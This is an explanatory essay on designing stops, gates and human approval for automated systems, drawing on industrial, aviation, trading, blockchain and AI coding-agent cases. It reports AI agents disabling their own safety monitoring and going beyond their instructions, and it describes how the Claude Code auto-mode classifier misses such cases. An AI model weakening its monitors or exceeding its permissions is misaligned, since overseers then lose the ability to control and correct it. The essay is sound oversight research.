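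A gate that has stopped refusing anything may also be broken. In 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug switched off several others with it. Four months later, the system generated more than a million orders for a single client's trade, at about 600 a second, until staff cancelled it. The exchange noticed the problem before the teams monitoring the system, who saw no alert because the check that would have raised one was off. A firm can find this fault earlier by regularly sending each gate a harmless test order it should refuse.

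## If the default is execute: making sure a stop arrives in time

When a gate would cost more than the harm it prevents, a designer may let actions go ahead and rely on an interrupt, which has to take effect before the point of no return. Measured from the moment the trouble starts, the condition is:

**time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time to the point of no return**

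Suppose a belt at a recycling plant carries waste towards a shredder at half a metre a second. A gas cylinder that could explode in the shredder lands on the belt six metres from it, so the operator has 12 seconds to stop the belt. The operator notices the cylinder after four seconds and takes three more to decide and press the stop button. The belt then takes two seconds to halt, so it stops after nine seconds, with three to spare. The table shows several variations on this example.

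| Case | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Total | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 s | 3 s | 2 s | 9 s | 12 s | In time |
| The operator is watching another screen | 9 s | 3 s | 2 s | 14 s | 12 s | Too late |
| The same, with a brake twice as fast | 9 s | 3 s | 1 s | 13 s | 12 s | Too late |
| The belt runs twice as fast | 4 s | 3 s | 2 s | 9 s | 6 s | Too late |
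| A metal detector stops the belt | 0.5 s | 0 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 12 s | In time |

When the operator is watching another screen, the cylinder reaches the shredder even though the button and the brake both work. Testing the button would not reveal this problem, because the test measures only the last two seconds. A change made for other reasons can also defeat a stop. A manager who doubles the belt speed to process more waste halves the time available to stop the belt, even though the emergency stop itself is unchanged.

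In this example, the interrupt's success rate (c in the expected-loss rule) is roughly the share of cylinders that the operator notices within seven seconds. If an operator usually takes four seconds but is distracted one time in five, c is about 0.8, so the average time is a poor guide to c.

Some harms build up gradually. If a faulty program sends a stream of bad payments, each one becomes irreversible separately, so a late stop still prevents those that have not gone out. The designer then needs to know how much harm each minute of delay adds.

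### Four kinds of interrupt

A stop button works only if someone is watching and can reach it. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action start the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The operator must not have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, which shortens the time to decide. To make the stop harder to undo by accident, it must hold until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

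An automatic limit stops the action when a measurement crosses a threshold. It saves most of the time a person would need to notice and decide, but it needs a working sensor, a sensible threshold and a connection to whatever performs the action. Without that connection, it is only an alarm that a person must respond to. If the sensor is off, the limit fails without warning. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring in two incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

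Even a working monitor may act too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether an AI agent is following its user's instructions and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. The check runs separately from the agent, so the agent may complete an action before the service flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo that action. For some kinds of request, the service sends an alert but cannot stop anything automatically. An alert may show that the service registered a block, but developers still have to check their own records to find out whether the agent stopped. OpenAI advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

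A veto window needs an announcement that reaches someone able to object, enough time for that person to check the action, and a reliable way to deliver the objection. The European Union's machinery regulation uses a veto window as a fallback. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal, and anyone exposed must have time to leave or prevent the start.

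A rollback reverses an action after it has happened, which in effect delays the point of no return. It needs a record of the earlier state and a way to restore everything the action changed. The earlier state also has to be safe under present conditions, which people can easily overlook when rushing to undo a recent change.

### Dead-man's controls

A dead-man's control changes a machine's movement from default-execute to default-block. The machine runs only while a person keeps giving a signal, for example by holding down a handle or pedal, and it stops when the signal ends.

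The EU regulation requires this kind of control for self-propelled machines that a driver steers on foot, which may move only through "sustained action" on the control. When somebody has to operate a machine with a guard removed, its dangerous functions may likewise work only while the operator keeps acting on the control, and only in conditions of reduced risk.

If the belt at the recycling plant ran only while the operator held down a pedal, and the operator fainted, the belt would stop two seconds after the pedal came up, even if nobody else noticed. But an operator looking at another screen could keep the pedal down while the cylinder travelled into the shredder. A dead-man's control protects against a missing operator much better than against an inattentive one, and wedging the pedal down defeats it.

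A machine under remote control can use a repeated message instead of a pedal. Suppose the controller sends a message every second and the machine begins to stop after three seconds without one. If the link breaks, the machine may run for up to three more seconds before it begins to stop. A shorter limit would reduce that time but cause more needless stops on a poor connection. The method suits only machines that are safe when stopped.

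### Why an emergency stop does not replace a guard

ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and does not allow designers to substitute it for guards or other safety functions. The EU regulation has the same rule. The earlier edition of the ISO standard, *Safety of machinery* (1996), called the emergency stop a "backup measure", for use when something else has failed.

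The timing condition explains why. In the standard's 1996 edition, the emergency stop diagram begins when a person realizes a stop is necessary. By then, part of the available time has passed, and the standard can't control how much. A hand close to a moving roller may be only a fraction of a second from injury, too little time for anyone to see the danger and reach a button. A fixed guard keeps the hand away from the roller even when nobody is watching.

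The EU regulation applies similar reasoning to guards that open. Opening such a guard must normally stop the machine. But if an operator could reach parts that are still moving after the power goes off, the guard must stay locked until the danger has passed. The regulation also exempts machines from having an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

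### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots to interrupt the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A single faulty sensor could trigger it.

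Pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. Trim switches on the control wheels stopped or reversed the stabilizer, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilots used them if the sensor reading stayed high. A pair of cutout switches stopped MCAS until somebody turned them back on. The cutout switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the crew then had to move the stabilizer by hand.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing all 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS and reported that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed.

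Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, act immediately to correct it and follow a memorized procedure if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions, which implied that pilots would need very little time to notice the problem and decide what to do. On that basis, Boeing classified unwanted operation of MCAS as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how strict the safety requirements were.

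Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the stabilizer to move this way. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crews had to find the right procedure while dealing with several competing warnings.

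The board compared the two accidents with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew had the same fault.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Lion Air flight | They corrected several movements and used the cutout switches. When they turned the switches back on, the problem returned, so they cut the system out again. | They finished the flight with manual trim. |
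| Lion Air 610 | They corrected the stabilizer repeatedly as it moved more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully correct the last few movements. | The aircraft crashed. |
| Ethiopian 302 | They partly corrected the first movement and fully corrected the second, then apparently used the cutout switches. | The aircraft crashed. |

The Lion Air 610 crew kept interrupting MCAS with the trim switches, but each time it paused only briefly and then restarted. ISO's rule for factory machines guards against this kind of repetition by requiring an emergency stop to hold until somebody resets it.

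The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cutout switches, which stop MCAS for good as long as they stay off. By then MCAS had already moved the stabilizer nose-down, and the switches left it there, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that somebody had turned the electric trim back on. Doing so also turned MCAS back on, and five seconds after the inputs the stabilizer automatically moved nose-down again.

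The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could produce, and develop ways to test assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method was available for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

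The board worked from preliminary accident reports, and three flights can't show how often crews would succeed. The earlier Lion Air crew stopped MCAS, so the interrupt could work. But none of the three crews responded the way Boeing had assumed, which is strong evidence against basing a safety case on an immediate response.

Better instructions did not prevent the second accident either. In November 2018, four months before it, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. A check before the action could have avoided the need for a quick response. The left and right sensor readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, which was clearly large enough for a gate that compared them to block MCAS.

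### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why nobody stopped them sooner.

Knight's order router received customers' "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

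In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag activated Power Peg on that server. Without the count, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions, which are shares it had sold without owning them.

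Knight had early warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. The router kept sending orders while the technology team looked for the cause.

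Deciding therefore took most of the 45 minutes, during which Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would have made some customers wait, because it handled about 1 percent or more of trading in listed US shares. But Knight could have seen that the orders were building up an enormous unwanted position without knowing why they were wrong. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have served it much better.

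In one attempt at a repair, the team made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to do what the eighth was doing. The older software had been harmless when no orders carried that flag, but the team rolled back the code without also changing the orders.

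The account where the positions were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the orders within about a second. Knight's main monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic stops for certain strategies, so the firm knew how to build them.

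### What US brokers must check before sending an order

A US rule already required more than a fast stop. Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) contains Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to prevent these orders from entering the market:

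- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that appear to be mistakes, because they exceed limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, or look like duplicates
- orders that do not meet legal requirements for entry, or that involve securities the customer or broker may not trade

The rule makes sending an order default-block. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't switch them off. According to SEC staff guidance, brokers must also restrict access to their trading systems to authorized people and ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. The reports help staff catch bad orders that get past the checks.

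The rule applied to Knight at the time of the accident. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but the router itself was creating the unwanted orders, and Knight lacked adequate checks between the router and the market. As with the gates for AI agents, the check needed to be as close as possible to the action. The SEC found that Knight could, for example, have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

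Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Before the accident, the firm had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. It had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A legal duty to have a gate is of limited use if the firm does not check every place where a bad order can originate.

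### Optimistic rollups and validity proofs

Blockchains allow a direct comparison between a long veto window and a gate. A rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and posts the results there in batches. The main chain must accept or reject each batch without reprocessing every transaction.

An optimistic rollup is default-execute. According to documentation from Arbitrum, which develops one such system, each batch of transactions stays open to dispute for a challenge period. A validator, a computer that checks the results, can challenge any it finds false. If no challenge succeeds before the period ends, the main chain confirms the result, and users can withdraw the assets that depend on it. A rollup with validity proofs is default-block because the main chain accepts a batch only after checking a cryptographic proof that the results are correct.

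| Situation | Optimistic rollup | Rollup with validity proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The batch is correct | The main chain confirms it after the challenge period. | The main chain accepts it once it has checked the proof. |
| The batch is false and somebody is watching | A successful challenge stops it. | It has no valid proof, so the main chain refuses it. |
| The batch is false and nobody is watching | The main chain confirms it. | The main chain refuses it. |
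| No message arrives | The batch goes through. | The batch waits. |

A veto window delays execution. According to Spark's *Challenge Period*, people who move funds from an optimistic rollup back to the main chain typically wait seven days, while validity proofs allow nearly immediate withdrawals. Some companies pay users early from their own money, but the companies then wait for the withdrawal instead.

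Arbitrum lists the typical challenge period on its main network, Arbitrum One, as 6.4 days, but the intended period was about a week. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* gives the default as 45,818 Ethereum blocks, or batches of transactions on the main chain. *Stage 1 update*, from L2BEAT, a site that rates the security of rollups, explains that this number assumed a new block about every 13 seconds. Ethereum later changed to one every 12 seconds, which shortened the period by more than half a day. Designers who set a veto window in blocks, messages or machine cycles need to recheck its length whenever the speed of the system changes.

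L2BEAT has reduced the minimum challenge period for its "Stage 1" rating from seven days to five. Arbitrum One, Base Chain, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain can now shorten their periods to five days without losing the rating.

The security of an optimistic rollup depends on at least one honest and vigilant participant, as Chainscore Labs points out. One is enough because any watcher can raise a challenge. If three watchers each missed 10 percent of false batches, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss one false batch in a thousand. But if they all ran the same faulty software, they might all miss the same batch.

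Watchers also need the power to object. Eco's *What is an optimistic rollup* reports that Optimism, the developer of another large rollup, introduced fraud proofs in 2024, after years of relying on a privileged party to reverse false results. During those years, an outsider who spotted fraud had to depend on that party to act. By 2026, both Arbitrum and Optimism allowed anyone to submit a fraud proof.

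A computer may find a false result quickly, but an attacker can still block the objection. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by Donnoh of L2BEAT, discusses this problem. A dispute on Arbitrum can take about 70 steps, of which the honest side makes 35, and each side has a limited total time for its moves. If that limit is seven days, an attacker who can keep the honest side's messages out of Ethereum's blocks could use up all of that time by delaying each of the 35 moves by about five hours. The defence therefore depends on people detecting the censorship early, within about a day in Donnoh's analysis.

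Donnoh also describes the case for a shorter challenge period. If users accept that such a powerful attack is extremely unlikely, the period needs to cover only weaker forms of censorship and the time to compute a proof. The L2 Interop Working Group, which discusses how rollups can work together, has considered cutting the period for Stage 1 rollups to one or two days. Its notes also include the idea of automatically extending or pausing the period when censorship is detected. If the detection works, that seems better than a long wait for everyone, because it adds time only when objections may not be getting through.

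Validity proofs don't need watchers, so they are the stronger design where the main danger is that a false batch goes unnoticed. But if the computers that produce the proofs stop working, new batches have to wait. And if the program that checks the proofs has a fault, the main chain may accept a false batch immediately, with no challenge period in which somebody could catch it.

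## Asking a person first or letting a person object

Many automated actions depend on what a person wants or knows, so a designer has to decide whether the system should ask that person first or act unless the person objects. If the person doesn't respond, the first approach, called management by consent, blocks the action, while the second, management by exception, lets it proceed. Management by consent seems safer when the process can wait, but it protects people only if the approver notices when a proposed action is wrong. Experiments with pilots and with users of AI agents have found that approvers often miss these errors.

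### What pilots preferred and what they noticed

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of them strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only after the pilot approves. They most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. About 78 percent said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both.

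*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) draws on survey data of this kind to distinguish two ways a proposed action can be wrong. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is bad, such as an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

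Olson and Sarter then tested whether pilots would notice such conflicts, in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents, each containing a different conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so allowed the automation to go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

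*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes flight computers that delete every altitude restriction stored for an approach when the pilot selects a different runway, on the assumption that the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the pilot to observe the restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they look at particular instruments to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they asked, and are therefore more likely to notice a missing action than an extra one.

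Automation can also weaken the knowledge a person needs to consent. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which a system automatically loaded air traffic control instructions into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice that a descent was impossible. When the aircraft climbed instead, they responded late or began looking for a fault in the autopilot.

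In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection, as one might expect, but so was low trust in the automation. Pilots who distrust a system may still not know where to look for its mistakes.

Only thirty pilots took part, and nobody was in danger in the simulator. But every descent contained a conflict, and conflicts are far rarer in ordinary flying. If the frequent conflicts made the pilots more alert, they would probably miss a larger share of them in ordinary flying.

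### Why stepping in is hard

The best argument for management by exception is that it saves a person's attention for the few situations that need it. Air traffic planners hoped for this in the 1990s when they proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

Dekker and Woods asked four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher to work through incidents under the proposed rules. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after its crew had announced a climb, while two streams of traffic were about to cross. The group could not tell how high the aircraft was or where it would land.

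One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Another said this would be "a mad scramble". They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre, but that would have flooded the controller with messages. They also considered controlling only the leading aircraft, but that might have pushed those aircraft into the others. A general warning would have given pilots little useful information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and they agreed on none of the options.

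When controllers step in and how they do it turned out to depend on each other. Early on, controllers don't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them. This is a lot of work, slows traffic and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. If controllers wait, they learn which ones it will affect, but they then have to give detailed instructions in the time left.

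Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm does not remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to choose its threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before there is a clear problem, and if it is high, the situation is already getting worse when the alarm sounds. Experience may not help much either, because when an early intervention works, no conflict follows and nobody learns whether it was necessary. Controllers may then start to wait longer, until a near miss makes them cautious again.

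The experiment can't show how often controllers would fail, because it involved only six people, still pictures of a radar screen and a system that did not exist. The group's failure to agree is more worrying because they had no strict time limit, while real controllers would have to decide as the aircraft kept moving.

Dekker and Woods recommended that automation continuously report how hard it is working to keep a process on target, so that a supervisor can see trouble building. Olson recounts an accident that shows why. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at cruising altitude, and as it slowed, its autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, which the crew could not easily see. When they disconnected the autopilot, the force they needed caught them off guard, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

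### A comparison that found no difference

*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) compared asking a person first (consent) with letting a person object (exception) in an unmanned-aircraft simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither as participants. Performance, workload and situational awareness did not differ significantly between the two.

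This does not establish that the two work equally well, because a study can miss a real difference if it has too few participants or if the task is too easy to separate good supervision from bad. The task may have been too easy here, since the study also found no significant difference between pilots and people with no experience of flying or air traffic control. Overall measures of performance may also hide the cases where the two defaults lead to different actions, such as when an operator fails to answer. The result is still evidence against any claim that one arrangement is much better for routine supervision.

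### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Requiring a person to approve a machine's action adds little if the person's only evidence comes from that machine. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The descending Tornado met the very broad criteria for that class. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

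The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

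The crew's approval was therefore close to a formality. They had little to check the system's classification against except the missing reply, and an aircraft with a broken transponder fails to reply just as an enemy missile does. The DCUB power-line scheme handles a similar ambiguity by treating a lost signal differently from a signal to trip or not to trip.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after a battery classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In this war, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of misclassification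 was dangerous. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it recognized would require new software, displays and training. With only a confirmation button added, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had one minute to decide and the same evidence.

### How often people approve what an AI agent asks

AI coding agents have made management by consent an everyday experience. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97 percent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

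A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. To count the bad requests that reviewers approve, someone has to know which ones are bad.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The published counts give this breakdown:

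| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

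Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so developers at work may be more careful. Still, the gap is large, and surveys of working developers support the same conclusion.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

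Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more requests, but it suggests that warning people about the danger is not enough.

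As users gain experience, they move from consent, where they approve each action first, towards exception, where they step in only when they object. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They still supervised the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which exposes them to the timing problems of any interrupt.

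*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request left out information that users needed.

### Asking less often

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. It launched "auto mode" in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and from August made it the default for new sessions on several plans.

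In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the current project without asking, because version control lets the user inspect and undo the edits. A classifier checks riskier actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. Risky actions therefore still need approval, but a program provides it, and the user's main role is to interrupt.

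The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations to keep them from influencing the classifier toward a bad decision. A human approver who reads an agent's confident explanation of why a deletion is safe can still be misled by it.

On 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be half that or nearly double. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning for it to overwrite the project's history. The pilots in the Boeing 757 experiment had the same difficulty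 with automation that did more than they had asked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

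Another way to ask less often is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

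| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw, while people who had set no rules approved fewer than half. Yan did not establish why, but people who had set rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions.

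In the other two groups, people saw either all 18 requests or only the 10 that the model referred, which included all seven excess actions. People who saw only the referred requests approved slightly more of the excess actions, so fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport, which a user might welcome even if they had not thought to ask for it.

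### What an approver's mistakes cost

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents a simple model of when asking is worthwhile. A robot is unsure whether a human would want it to take an action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The paper shows that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working if it is uncertain about what the human wants and the human is at least somewhat rational.

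Let U be the value of the action to the human, which is negative if the action is harmful. Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worth less than either alternative, because it keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones.

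Suppose an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting for a perfect approver is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the approver is wrong with probability e for both good and bad actions, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e = 8 − 14e.

| Approver | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 8.0 | 6.0 |
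| Wrong 10% of the time | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong 50% of the time | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Approves everything | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the approver is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. That limit falls as the automation improves. If 99 percent of its proposals are good, acting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, where e is the approver's error rate, so waiting is better only if the approver is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tension. A robot that is confident about what the human wants, and knows that the human makes mistakes, has less reason to accept being switched off. A very uncertain robot defers readily but does little useful work.

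People who approve nearly everything make a different kind of mistake from the one in this formula. They rarely block a good action but let most bad ones through, so asking them does little direct harm and little good. An approver who allows every good action and catches 13.6 percent of bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, raises the value in the first example from 2 to about 2.8. If the interruption reduces the value by more than 0.8, the system should not ask. With a perfect approver, that limit would be 6.

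The expected-loss rule supports a similar warning. In the payment example, the gate was already not worth using at a miss rate of 40 percent, and the testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands.

The off-switch game treats the approver's accuracy as given, but a designer can influence it. The model also assumes that whoever decides to bypass the human has judged the stakes correctly, which is a good reason to leave that decision to the designer rather than the agent.

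### How to make an approval informative

An approval is informative only if the person would have refused a bad request. The most direct way to check this is to plant harmless test requests that look dangerous and count the refusals, as Anthropic did. A designer can use the results to estimate m, the share of harmful actions that get through, which can't be estimated from approval rates.

Reviewers have limited attention, so the number of requests matters. A reviewer with half an hour a day can spend six seconds on each of 300 requests or a minute and a half on each of 20. The drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test suggests that long runs of requests make reviews worse, though Yan's results show that shortening the run is not enough by itself. Removing the harmless requests should help most when the reviewer also gets better information about the rest.

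Many approval requests show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks short and routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A useful request would list the command's effects, such as which files it will delete, who will receive a message or how much it will spend, and say whether anyone can undo them. Yan's participants saw descriptions of this kind and blocked 40 to 60 percent of the excess actions, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. This is consistent with the descriptions having helped, but the tasks were too different to prove it.

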